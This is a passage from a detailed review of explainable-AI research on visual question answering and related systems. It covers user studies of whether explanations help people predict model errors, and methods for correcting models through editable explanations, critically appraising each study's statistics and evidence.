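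### Learning from the system's past answers

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied whether ordinary people could learn the regular faults of Vicki, an attention-based network that chose from 1,000 possible answers. These faults included naming the dominant colour of the scene when the question was about a small object, and answering from the first few words of the question.

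The study involved 280 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a single question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What time is it?", paired with 100 pictures, 50 for training and 50 for testing. Some workers predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During training, some workers learned after each prediction whether Vicki had been right or what it had answered. Nobody received this feedback during the test.

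| Basis for the prediction | Vicki right or wrong? | Vicki's exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same guess every time | 58.3% (always "right") | 13.4% (always "no") |
| Vicki's most common answer to that question | Not applicable | 31.4% |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback on 50 pictures | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Feedback improved people's predictions of failures by about 13 percentage points and of exact answers by about 30. Part of the second gain came from learning which answers Vicki tended to give. When asked the time, for example, Vicki usually gave a period such as "daytime" instead of a clock time. But people with feedback did about 20 points better than they would have by memorising the most common answer, so they had also learned how Vicki's answers varied with the picture. They learned this even though the task used random pictures, many of which did not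 suit the question.

The explanations were a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), attention maps over the picture and the words of the question, and Grad-CAM overlays. Chandrasekaran and colleagues added explanations to the feedback in both phases, added them only during training, or showed them only during the test to people who had received no feedback. None of these set-ups produced a significant improvement.

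Tests with automatic predictors suggest that the bar chart was useless because it contained little information about when Vicki would fail. A simple rule based on Vicki's confidence in its top answer predicted failures with 60% accuracy, barely better than always guessing "right". A small network that used Vicki's confidence in all 1,000 answers reached 81%, so a better warning was available, but five bars could not show it.

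The Grad-CAM overlays may have contained clues that people missed. A network that received the question and the overlay predicted failures with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 65% for one that received the question and general features of the picture. Both networks had learned from far more than 50 examples, so their scores are better evidence of how informative the inputs were than of how people compare with machines. People may also see clues that aren't there. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

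The experiment could have missed a small benefit. If the researchers tested every explanation in every set-up, each of the 22 conditions had only about 13 of the 280 workers.

### Explanations that exposed wrong answers

Alipour and colleagues tested SRI's interface on 90 people in six groups of 15. A control group saw no explanations. The other groups saw attention maps; object-level attention; a combination of boxes, scene graph and sentence; all the explanations; or attention maps they could redraw. Participants made as many predictions as they could in an hour, 10,513 in total. After each prediction, everyone, including the control group, saw the correct answer and the system's top five answers with their probabilities.

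People with explanations predicted the outcome significantly better than people without them when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001), but not when it was right (p = 0.061). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. Alipour and colleagues write that the improvement was significant only when the system was wrong, but their chart gives a p-value of 0.0001 for all trials together.

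An operator most needs to predict wrong answers, but users can get better at this just by becoming more suspicious. Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a user foresees 48 of the successes and 16 of the 40 failures. If explanations only make her more suspicious, she might foresee 42 successes and 22 failures. She would catch 55% of the failures instead of 40%, but her total of correct predictions would stay at 64. Overall prediction accuracy improved in the SRI experiment, which suggests that its explanations did more than make people suspicious, provided the statistical test is sound.

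Before each prediction, participants rated how helpful the explanations were. Higher ratings went with better predictions when the system was right, but worse predictions when it was wrong. So although explanations helped participants foresee errors on average, the ones rated most helpful tended to obscure them. This may be because users take a bad-looking explanation as a warning but are reassured by a neat one even if the answer is wrong.

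The group that saw every kind of explanation did no better than the others. In interviews, some participants said there was too much information or the explanations contradicted each other. These participants found the contradictions confusing, although a contradiction could in principle warn of an error.

The groups that received explanations alternated between blocks of five trials with explanations and five without. Alipour and colleagues report that predictions improved within the explained blocks and conclude that participants had built a better mental model of the system. But a better mental model should also help when the explanations are absent. If the improvement occurred mainly in the explained blocks, people may have learned to read the explanations rather than to understand the system.

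### Why the two experiments may disagree

| | Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Alipour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 280 | 90 |
| Trials per person | 100 | About 56 to 275 on average, depending on the group |
| Questions | One per person, seven in all | Varied, from 3,969 picture-question pairs |
| Yes/no and counting questions | Included | Excluded |
| Feedback | Only for some, during training | For everybody, after every trial |
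| Main analysis | Averages across people | Test on individual trials |

The choice of questions is probably an important reason. Somebody who has seen Vicki answer the same question 50 times already knows a lot about its next answer, so an explanation adds little. With thousands of different questions, past trials are less informative and details of the current case matter more. An analyst's questions vary too, which makes the SRI experiment more realistic in this respect. However, it excluded yes/no questions, such as the analyst's question about the roof. If a system tends to answer "no" regardless of the image, an overlay is unlikely to show it.

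Both experiments compared people who received only feedback with people who also received explanations, so feedback alone does not explain the disagreement. The kinds of explanation did differ. SRI's boxes, scene graphs and sentences used human annotations of the pictures, and Vicki's explanations did not. But this difference does not fully account for the disagreement either, because Alipour and colleagues report higher overall accuracy in every explanation group, including the one that saw only attention maps.

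The time people spent on each trial may also have affected the results. The control group averaged 275 trials per person, and the group with all the explanations averaged 56. If everybody used the full hour, the control group spent about 13 seconds on each trial and the other group about 64. People in the explanation groups also had to rate the explanations before predicting, so they may have done better partly because they looked at the picture for longer. A control group with random overlays, like the one in Chu and colleagues' study, could have tested this.

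The statistical test is another reason for caution. Alipour and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which compares counts of correct and incorrect predictions and treats each prediction as independent. But the predictions came from 90 people, some of whom were probably better at the task than others. A group of 15 that happened to include several good predictors would do better over thousands of trials even if the explanations didn't help. Alipour and colleagues mention no correction for this.

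A common approximate correction divides the chi-squared value by

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the average number of trials per person, here about 117, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two trials by the same person. If *ρ* were 0.05, *D* would be about 6.8, and the 10,513 trials would be worth about 1,550 independent ones. In a simple comparison of two groups, the overall p-value of 0.0001 would rise to about 0.14, which is not significant. With a *ρ* of 0.01, it would be about 0.008, which still is. The true value of *ρ* is unknown. The result for wrong answers may be more robust, because its p-value could be far below the 0.0001 that the paper gives as an upper limit.

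The Vicki experiment provides stronger evidence for the benefit of feedback than for either result about explanations, because that benefit was large and appeared in both tasks. This suggests letting military operators practise on images with known answers before they rely on a system, whatever explanations its interface offers.

### Four rules written by hand

Learning a system's error patterns through practice takes time, so the EQUAS team tried describing them to people directly. Ferguson and colleagues examined a large set of questions, pictures and answers from a VQA system and wrote a global explanation with four rules. According to these rules, the system "usually gets 'how many' questions right if the answer is 2", is almost always right if the answer is a sport, an animal or a location, is almost always wrong if it has to read letters or numbers, and is right slightly more often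 than wrong in all other cases.

About 200 crowd workers saw these rules on every screen while they predicted whether the system would answer correctly, and about 200 others made the same predictions without them. Both groups learned whether each prediction was right, but not what the system had answered. The rules raised prediction accuracy from 61.4% to 63.9%, a small but statistically significant amount.

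The average gain of 2.5 points may reflect a larger gain on some questions, because the last rule helps little with the cases it covers. If the other three rules applied to a quarter of the questions, a ten-point gain on those would account for the whole improvement. People without the rules could also work out some of the rules from the feedback, which would have narrowed the gap.

Rules like these could supply the short list of known weaknesses that an operator reads before a mission. They are difficult to write because somebody needs many examples with known answers from the relevant sensor and region, and has to recheck the rules whenever the model changes.

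### Learning about birds

Another EQUAS study used explanations to teach people a skill the system already had. Goyal and colleagues taught 26 graduate students in machine learning to tell similar birds apart. Each session covered two species, with nine pictures for training and five for testing. When a student chose the wrong species in training, one version of the interface only reported the mistake, another added a Grad-CAM overlay, and a third showed which region of the bird would have to change for it to look like the other species. No explanations appeared during the test.

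Students scored 71.09% without explanations, 74.29% with Grad-CAM and 78.77% with the counterfactual explanations. The improvement from no explanation to counterfactuals was significant only at an 87% confidence level, below the usual 95%. In a smaller study of nine people with no knowledge of machine learning, counterfactuals raised the score from 61.7% to 72.4%. Ferguson and colleagues later described the students as "lay people", which made the result look more general than it was.

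Even a firm result would show that the students had learned about birds, not about the system, because they never had to predict the classifier's answers. Someone who can tell an auklet from a cormorant may not know when the classifier confuses them. The skill could still help with oversight, because an analyst who can distinguish two missile launchers herself is better able to check the system's answer. But if the classifier had learned to distinguish them by the terrain behind them, she would learn from its explanations to look at the terrain.

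### When saliency maps help

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's performance with images. Of these, 47 compared the maps with no explanation. Among the 47, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. These percentages overlap because some studies found different effects in different conditions.

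The task mattered more than the method used to produce the map.

| What people had to do | Usual effect of saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Detect that a system relies on the wrong feature | Benefit, more consistently than in any other task |
| Learn to distinguish similar categories | Benefit, in a small number of studies |
| Understand why a system confuses two lookalikes | No benefit, and sometimes harm |
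| Classify a picture with the system's help | Little or no benefit |

Müller explains this by arguing that a saliency map shows where the system found its evidence but not how it interpreted that evidence. A map can therefore reveal that a detector relies on shadows, but if a classifier confuses two species of fox, the map highlights the fox whether the answer is right or wrong.

Explanations helped people judge the AI mostly when it was wrong, as in the SRI experiment, but helped them judge the picture only when the AI was right. This makes sense because a strange highlight can warn somebody looking for the AI's mistakes but misdirects somebody looking for a tumour or a tank. Some doctors, for example, saw disease in healthy images after viewing explanation maps. Experts classifying sonar images of mines became no more accurate.

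Results for VQA were as mixed as those for other tasks. Of six studies in the review, one found that explanations helped throughout, two (including the Vicki experiment) found no benefit, and three (including SRI's) found that the effect depended on factors such as whether the system was right. In one of these three, Ray and colleagues found that showing the system's answers to related questions helped people more than saliency maps did.

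These counts are rough because they don't include the size of each effect, and only 53% of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance. At least 62% used lay participants. The review's findings still support the argument in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets people verify the answer.

### Explained answers from multimodal models

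The review covers saliency maps, whereas multimodal language models usually produce explanations in sentences. Recent studies suggest that people still struggle to recognise errors from an explanation alone, but do better when the interface lets them check the explanation.

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, asked people to judge a model's answers without seeing the picture. An officer who received a text summary over a radio link too slow for images would be in the same position. In one example, the model answers that a photograph was taken at noon and cites a clock and the shadows. The explanation sounds convincing, but the correct answer is "afternoon".

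The researchers calculated two quality scores for each explanation. Visual fidelity is the share of its claims about the picture that a second model confirms, which was 0.50 in this case. Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation supports the chosen answer rather than the alternatives:

$$\text{contrastiveness} = \frac{P(\text{explanation supports the chosen answer})}{\sum_{\text{all answers}} P(\text{explanation supports that answer})}$$

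A language program hides any mention of the possible answers, then estimates these probabilities. For the photograph, they were 0.98 for "noon", 0.72 for "afternoon" and close to zero for the other two options, which gives a score of about 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, a sign that the reasons are weak.

On one set of questions, people who saw the combined score judged the answers 11.1 percentage points more accurately than people who saw only the explanation. They also believed wrong answers 15.4 percentage points less often. Each condition had 30 participants. He et al. also showed random scores to one group, and the real scores led to better judgements, so the benefit came from the information in the score and not just from seeing a number.

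Giving the same numbers a different label, such as general AI confidence, made little difference. People seem to have used the numbers to judge whether the answer was right, without needing to know what they measured. Every group saw an explanation, so the study does not show whether the explanations themselves were useful. The scores also depend on the second model. With a different set of questions, the scores did not separate GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones. He and colleagues attribute this mainly to an answer key that marked some valid answers as wrong.

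Without such a score, readers have to find the faults in an explanation themselves. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in a vision-language model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Each of 800 crowd workers read one example and reported whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Reasoning | Workers who reported an error |
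|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| An important step left out | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Missing steps were the hardest fault to notice, and Park and colleagues found that they were also the most common in the reasoning that six models produced normally. In a military report, the missing step might be considering whether a tank is a decoy. A confident tone also made workers less likely to report an error, equivalent to lowering a reporting rate of 50% to about 38%. People tended to trust reasoning when they agreed with its verdict (a correlation of 0.82).

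This experiment tested whether people could find faults in the reasoning, not whether they could foresee a wrong answer. It also used moral questions, which often have no agreed answer. Analysts may do better with factual questions about equipment they know. But the workers were asked to look for an error, which a busy operator may not do unprompted.

Answers about documents are easier to check, because the user can read the evidence. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that marks the parts of a page relevant to the question and then draws a box around the predicted location of the answer. In the more accurate of two versions, the system crops the page to that box and answers from the crop alone. If a user asks for a delivery date and the box contains a supplier's name,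 the user can easily see the mistake.

In a small test with 17 participants, people reliably distinguished right answers from wrong ones and could find the correct answer from the explanations alone. The explanations may have helped because their boxes covered much more of the correct area when the system's answer was right (an average of 70% on one dataset) than when it was wrong (13%).

This design can reduce accuracy. On a larger set of documents, the system answered 61% of questions correctly, compared with 80% for a conventional model that does not show where its answers come from. The conventional model divided each page into eight times as many patches, so some of the difference may be due to finer detail rather than to the explanations.

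## Can users correct a system by editing its explanation?

If a document system draws its box around a supplier's name instead of a delivery date, the user can see the mistake and find the date herself, but the system may make the same mistake on the next invoice. The EQUAS team wanted users to correct the explanation and have the system act on the change. Experiments by this team and others show that edits can change what a system does, but there is much less evidence that they make it more accurate. One large gain had little to do with what people had marked, and edits to an aircraft detector made almost no difference. People helped most in a simpler task, choosing among five routes for a navigation system.

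### Why the EQUAS team made explanations editable

The team began by showing users heat maps, lists of features and sentences, all of which they could only look at. According to Ferguson and colleagues, these helped people estimate how competent a system was in general, but only slightly affected their predictions about particular cases. The researchers then tried having people write explanations for the system, and having the system use its own explanations to choose a better answer.

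This led them to the idea that users could control a system through its explanations. Users need an interface they can understand, and an explanation already presents part of the system in that form. If users can edit the explanation, and engineers make the system follow the edit, users can redirect the system without programming it. The team hoped to extend this to plans. A system that can predict its own actions and give reasons for them could let a user change both, which Ferguson and colleagues call "deep tasking". For example, a drone ordered to photograph a bridge might also be given the aim of finding out whether lorries can cross it. If cloud hides the bridge, the drone could look for fresh tracks on the far bank.

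Ferguson and colleagues describe three levels of explanation.

| Level | Purpose | What designers have to do | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reveal how the system works | Translate its internal workings into a compact form that people understand | Debugging, judging trustworthiness, better mental models |
| 2 | Help the user make better choices | Anticipate what the user needs to know | Appropriate trust, better predictions, satisfied users |
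| 3 | Let user and system collaborate | Keep track of their common ground, the knowledge that both can take for granted | Teamwork, reliance in both directions, teaching in both directions |

For the analyst with the aerial photograph, a level 1 explanation might be an overlay on the roof. At level 2, when she asks about a small building, the interface would warn her that the system does badly on them. At level 3, she could mark the highlighted roof as rusty metal, and the system would use this in later answers and show her that it had done so. The system would need some model of what she knows, which is far more than an overlay requires. Most teams in DARPA's programme started at level 1, and many moved to level 2. A few, including EQUAS, began to explore level 3 in the final year.

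Ferguson and colleagues suggest that common ground may be the main reason good explanations create trust. In conversation, people implicitly commit to being understood, and an explanation may give the impression that the system has made the same commitment. If they are right, this is also a risk, because a system can give that impression without being able to track what its user has understood.

They also write that the usefulness of explanations "rises considerably" when users can edit or explore them. Their own experiments with interactive explanations, which they describe as still at a formative stage, are too weak to support this claim.

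### An edit needs something to act on

Editing an explanation changes the answer only if the system uses the explanation to compute that answer. If a second network wrote the sentence about the roof after the first network had answered, the analyst could rewrite the sentence without changing the answer.

Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference*, propose building models with "hooks", intermediate choices that the model has to make explicitly and that a user can inspect and change. They compare a hook to a lever that sends a train left or right. Without the lever, an observer may be able to predict where the train will end up but not which track it will take. In a simplified form of their mathematics, a model with a hook *z* computes the probability of an answer *y* to an input *x* as

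$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\; p(z \mid x)$$

Suppose the hook records which building the analyst's question is about. The model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. The probability of "yes" is 0.9 if the question is about A and 0.2 if it is about B. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, so the model answers "yes". The analyst notices that A is on the wrong side of the river and sets the hook to B. The probability of "yes" falls to 0.2, so the answer changes to "no".

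The calculation also works in reverse. Given the answer "yes", the probability that the model chose building A is 0.63/0.69, or about 0.91. A user can therefore work back from an output to the internal choice that probably led to it. Gehrmann and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a tool for summarising documents, in which the hook could determine which words of the original are important enough to include.

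Hooks have to be part of the model's design, so an agency cannot add them to a vendor's closed model. They also help only if the user understands the choice. The choice of building is a good hook for an image analyst, but one of the 512 numbers in a question summary is not, because she could not interpret it.

### Redrawing the attention map

Users can influence the answers of SRI's VQA system by editing its attention map, because the map's weights are part of the computation. Alipour and colleagues let one group of participants redraw the map, a method they call active attention. Like the other groups, these participants first made a prediction and saw the result. They then drew a new map to try to correct a wrong answer or change a right one. The network multiplied the image features by the new map and answered again.

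In the earlier notation for the network, each cell's numbers *φ<sub>l</sub>* become *m<sub>l</sub>φ<sub>l</sub>*, where *m<sub>l</sub>* is the value the user drew there. A value of zero erases the cell, and a larger value strengthens its influence relative to the others.

The 15 people in this group completed 1,021 trials. They were more confident in their first predictions than people in the other explanation groups, but their predictions were less accurate on average. Over the session, they got much better at predicting the answers that their own maps produced. Alipour and colleagues take the group's confidence as a sign that interaction builds a better mental model, but higher confidence with lower accuracy looks more like overconfidence. The group was small, so a few weak participants could also have lowered its average accuracy.

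Alipour and colleagues suggest that the result may occur because the map controls only what the network takes from the picture. Redrawing it may therefore change nothing if the network is answering from the question alone. They also suggest that users might learn more from several rounds of redrawing than from one.

They measured how well people predicted the system's answers but give no figure for how often redrawing the map corrected a wrong one. That figure matters more for a mission, and it would also have to count the right answers that users changed to wrong ones. The result would also depend on whether users know where to look. An analyst who can see the thatched roof hardly needs the system's answer, but a sonar watchkeeper might know which line on the display comes from a contact without being able to say what kind of ship it is. A user with a strong hunch might also keep redrawing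 the map until the system gives the answer she expects, which would then not be independent evidence that she was right.

### Training a network on what people marked

A redrawn map affects one answer, but changing how a network answers in general requires changing its weights. In *Taking a HINT*, part of the work on EQUAS, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a VQA network using regions that people had marked as important. They wanted to stop it from answering from the question alone, for example by calling bananas yellow when the ones in the picture are green.

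The marks came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a blurred picture and a question, and sharpened parts of the picture until they could answer. There were 40,554 of these marked examples, covering about 6% of the training data. The method, Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), compares two scores for each region that an object detector proposes. The human score is

$$s_r = \frac{E_{\text{in}}(r)}{E_{\text{in}}(r) + E_{\text{out}}(r)}$$

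where *E*<sub>in</sub> is the average amount of human attention inside region *r* and *E*<sub>out</sub> the average outside it. The network's score, *α<sub>r</sub>*, adapts Grad-CAM. It adds up the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features, and so estimates how sensitive that answer is to the region. HINT then penalises the network for every pair of regions that it ranks in a different order from people:

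$$L = \sum_{\text{misordered pairs}} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

The last term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, and *λ* sets its weight. Suppose people give the bananas 0.9, the fruit stand 0.4 and a price sign 0.2, while the network gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The network has ranked the bananas below both other regions, so the ranking penalty is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. It has the stand and the sign in the right order, so that pair adds nothing.

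Selvaraju and colleagues tested the network on VQA-CP, a dataset on which models score poorly if they guess answers from the question alone. For example, the most common answer to "what sport" questions might be "tennis" in the training set but "volleyball" in the test set. All the methods below used the same base model, Up-Down.

| Method | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
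| Up-Down alone | 39.49% | 45.21% | 11.96% | 42.98% |
| Attention weights trained to match human marks | 39.37% | 43.02% | 11.89% | 45.00% |
| Best earlier method, which discourages answering from the question and uses no marks | 41.17% | 65.49% | 15.48% | 35.48% |
| HINT | 46.73% | 67.27% | 10.61% | 45.88% |

HINT beat the best earlier method by 5.56 percentage points (8 according to the paper's introduction). With marks for only 1.5% of the data, it still beat Up-Down by about 5 points. On the standard dataset, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.85% to 63.38%.

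Training the attention weights to match the marks did not help. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that the layers after the attention step can still produce an answer without using the picture. The results of a covering test like the one they had used on Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the attention weights, against 0.48 with the gradient scores. In this network, the attention map was a poor guide to which regions affected the answer.

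The results by question type raise doubt about how much the human marks contributed to HINT's improvement over Up-Down. Most of that improvement came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose by 22 points, compared with about 3 for "other" questions. The earlier method had gained nearly as much on yes/no questions without any human marks.

### Random marks worked as well

To test this doubt, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the HINT training with the human scores reversed, so that it favoured irrelevant regions, and separately with random scores.

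| Marks used in training | VQA-CP test | VQA-CP training set | Standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Up-Down alone) | 40.1% | 84.0% | 64.4% |
| Regions people found relevant | 48.2% | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 71.2% | 60.3% |
| Random regions | 48.1% | 72.0% | 59.5% |
| Random regions, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 71.9% | 59.4% |

On the VQA-CP test, the differences between networks trained on relevant, irrelevant and random marks were not statistically significant. The networks also tended to get the same questions right, with about 90% agreement between the one trained on relevant marks and the others. Similarly, a related method that Wu and Mooney developed and trained on written explanations scored 49.1% with relevant regions and 49.2% with irrelevant ones.

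Shrestha and colleagues argue that accuracy rises because the extra penalty makes the network fit its training data less closely, as the third column shows, and so rely less on the question alone when it answers. This helps on VQA-CP because the test set reverses the patterns between questions and answers found in the training set. To check the explanation, they dropped the marks and penalised the network for giving any answer a high score, right or wrong. Applying this penalty to 1% of the data brought accuracy to 48.9%.

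Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small rise in accuracy on the standard dataset. Shrestha and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they trained only on the marked examples, but rose slightly when they used the whole training set.

Networks trained on relevant regions relied on them more often than the other networks did. Even so, in HINT's correct answers, the most influential region was among the three that mattered most to people only 29.76% of the time. Human marks can therefore shift a network's attention towards the marked regions, but this experiment gives no reason to think that the shift produced the gain in accuracy. In its 2021 retrospective, the EQUAS team still attributes the gain to better use of the picture and does not mention the critique.

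*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such tests are themselves flawed. An object detector often misses or misidentifies the object that a question is about. The network then cannot base its answer on that object, however well people have marked it, so including such questions in the test dilutes any benefit. These detection errors also spoil the training examples. Matching people's marks to detected objects by position adds more noise, because it also selects nearby objects. In one dataset, an average of 5.4 objects per question were marked as relevant when matching by position, compared with 2.6 when matching by meaning.

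This could explain why good marks did no better than random ones, but the original evidence still does not support HINT, since random marks produced the whole gain. An agency that asks its analysts to mark thousands of images should train a second model on random marks before attributing any improvement to the analysts' expertise.

### Rewriting one rule

HINT needs thousands of marked pictures. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), who also received funding from the EQUAS contract, developed a way to change one behaviour of a network with a handful of examples. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, they worked on networks that generate pictures, such as photographs of churches, rather than networks that answer questions.

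The user makes the change in three steps. In one example, she copies a rider's helmet from one generated picture, pastes it on a horse's head in another, and selects a few more horses' heads to show where the change should apply. From then on, the network puts hats on the horses it generates. An edit takes about eight seconds on one graphics processor.

The method treats one layer of the network as a memory. A "key" is the list of numbers that represents a context, such as the top of a horse's head, and a "value" is what the layer draws there. The layer's weights *W* turn keys into values by multiplication, *v* = *Wk*. To store a new value for the key *k*<sub>*</sub>, the program changes the weights to

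$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad C = KK^T$$

where *K* contains the existing keys and *Λ* sets the size of the change. Every row of the weights changes by a multiple of the same list of numbers, which mathematicians call a rank-one change. *C* takes account of how much the keys overlap, so that changing one disturbs the others as little as possible.

In an invented example, a memory has two weights. The key for a dome is (1, 0) and the key for a tower is (1, 1). The user wants to change the value for domes from 3 to 7.

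| Weights | Value for a dome | Value for a tower |
|---|---|---|
| Original: (3, 2) | 3 | 5 |
| Add 4 to the first weight: (7, 2) | 7 | 9 |
| Edit by the formula: (7, −2) | 7 | 5 |

The simple edit makes the output for the towers wrong because both keys use the first weight. The formula gives *C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>*</sub> = (1, −1) and *Λ* = 4, so it offsets the change to the first weight with an opposite change to the second. A real layer stores far more keys than it can keep perfectly separate, so the formula can only minimise the total disturbance. Real layers also include steps that are not simple multiplication, so the program finds *Λ* by trial and adjustment.

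Bau and colleagues used the method to replace domes with spires in a model that generates pictures of churches. It changed 92% of the dome pixels, whereas retraining all the weights changed 41% and altered the rest of the picture much more. Replacing domes with trees was harder, and the method changed only 49% of the dome pixels. They also removed the imitation watermarks that the generator had learned from stock photographs. In 1,000 pictures, there were 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom before the edit, and none afterwards.

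Removing a detector's reliance on shadows this cleanly would be useful, but the experiments do not show that it is possible. A person can see recurring patterns in a generator's pictures, but a detector returns only a label and a confidence, so the user would first need a reliable way to find the faulty rule. An edit may also change less than the user expects. Ferguson and colleagues report that a face generator stored separate rules for children and adults, so editing one left the other unchanged. A correction for lorries in the desert might likewise fail in snow. Because the edit affects every later output, testers would have to retest the detector before anyone relied on it.

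### A detector from one picture of an aircraft

In the EQUAS team's most directly military experiment, the system has to learn to find a new type of aircraft in images from a single picture of it. One example isn't enough to determine which details belong to the aircraft. If the picture shows it on a concrete runway, the system may give the concrete as much weight as the wings. A person knows the runway isn't part of the aircraft, so human knowledge ought to help.

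In one version of the experiment, the system trained a linear classifier, which multiplies the strength of each feature in an image by a weight and adds up the results. The system then used a rule of thumb to choose five features, and a crowd worker picked one to treat as evidence against the aircraft. The system gave that feature the most negative weight. The worker's choice counted as correct if the change improved the detector.

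Workers chose correctly 38% of the time, against 20% for random choice, so they understood something about the features. But the detector hardly changed. Ferguson and colleagues measured it by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its reports that are right) and recall (the share of the aircraft that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

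The average change in F1 score was 0.006. For comparison, a detector that finds six of ten aircraft and raises four false alarms has an F1 score of 0.60, and removing one false alarm would raise it to 0.63.

This happened because workers were wrong 62% of the time, and their mistakes damaged the detector. For example, if a correct choice raised the score by 0.05 and a wrong one lowered it by 0.021, the average effect would be a gain of about 0.006 (0.38 × 0.05 − 0.62 × 0.021). Making a chosen feature the most negative of all is a drastic edit. A smaller edit might have limited the damage, as might letting workers decline to choose.

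Normally, a developer would test each edit and discard the harmful ones. Ferguson and colleagues could score the edits because they had held back a set of labelled images. A user with only one picture of a new aircraft has no such set, so they have to make the right edit without being able to test it.

In another version, users built a detector from scratch by painting over "aspects" of the picture, which are distinctive parts such as a wing tip. The interface searched a database for images with similar regions and showed the closest matches. Users could then mark regions in those images as further examples of the aspect or as things to avoid, and the system combined the finished aspects in a small two-layer network. This gave users much more freedom than choosing from a list of five. Some improved the detector by marking only things to avoid, which the designers had not intended.

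Ferguson and colleagues give no scores for the painted aspects. Their work was unfinished when they wrote in 2021, and they were still looking for the best way for users to mark what the detector should ignore. They observed that people with some knowledge of the system seemed to do better than crowd workers. If that holds, an image analyst who knows aircraft well may still need training in how the detector uses her marks.

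The team released a demonstrator of this second version. XAITK's *Explainable Question Answering System (EQUAS) demo system* describes it as demonstration software and a source of parts for other systems. Despite its name, it identifies aircraft and does not answer questions. It uses VGG16, an older image network, which the team trained on aircraft pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. The team left ten aircraft classes out of training so that users could build a detector for each from a single picture.

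The application limits how many aspects a user can create, because evaluating the detector might otherwise use too much memory. To run it on the aircraft data, users also have to download large classifier files separately and put them in the right folder. An agency could use the demonstrator to try out the idea with its own analysts, but would have to build its own system for real work.

### Choosing among routes

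In another EQUAS experiment, a navigation system had to follow a written instruction through a photorealistic reconstruction of a building. It generated 30 possible routes, and a second model scored how well each one matched the instruction. A person then saw the five best-scoring routes and chose the one that seemed to follow the instruction most closely, without having to understand any features.

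| Who chose the route | How closely it followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| The system alone | 60.2% |
| A person, from the system's five best | 69.0% |
| A perfect judge, from the same five | 84.6% |

People raised the score by 8.8 percentage points, a relative gain of 14.6%. Ferguson and colleagues give the gain as 9.2% in one sentence and 13% in another, but neither matches their scores. The improvement looks substantial on any of these figures, although the researchers do not say how many people took part or how much individuals differed. People still achieved only about 36% of the possible improvement, so recognising the best route was not easy.

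A displayed route explains what the system will do but not why. Its faithfulness is easy to check, because the system then follows the route the person has chosen. A mistake also affects only one journey, whereas a bad edit to the aircraft detector affected every later search. The method requires the system to know the building in advance, so a robot entering an unmapped building could not show its operator five complete routes. An operator in a hurry might also just accept the first route shown.

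### Driving systems that take advice

Users can also correct a system by telling it what to do in ordinary language. Researchers at Berkeley, another team in DARPA's programme, developed this approach for self-driving cars. *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) presents a model that takes advice during the journey. A passenger can give it a goal ("drive slow in a school zone") or point out something to look at ("there is a pedestrian crossing").

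A car that depends on such advice needs an attentive passenger. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, therefore moved the advice to the training stage, in the form of rules such as "if the road is wet, slow down". Their model has four parts:

- An image encoder identifies what is in the scene, object by object.
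- An observation generator writes a sentence about what matters for driving, such as "The road is wet".
- A third network turns this sentence into a command, such as "Slow down".
- A controller uses the command and the image to plan the car's path and speed for the next three seconds.

The sentence and the command each serve as an explanation and as a step in the computation, much like the hooks that Gehrmann and colleagues propose. They also let the user see whether the advice has taken effect. Kim and colleagues consider this essential, because people who give advice need acknowledgement that the car is following it. This is a modest version of the common ground that the EQUAS team wanted at level 3. However, the controller also receives the image directly, so the command may not be the only reason the car slows down. If the observation generator does not report that the road is wet, the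 rule about wet roads has no effect.

Kim and colleagues report that their model predicted human driving at least as well as earlier models. They also tested it with people in a driving simulator and concluded that users can trust a system more when it takes advice. That trust may not always be appropriate. Someone who has taught a car to slow down on wet roads may assume that it will also slow down on ice, and a soldier who has taught a supply vehicle to avoid soft ground may assume that it will also avoid a flooded track. A trial could include situations that the advice only seems to cover and record whether people take over in time.

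## What have trials with military tasks and users found?

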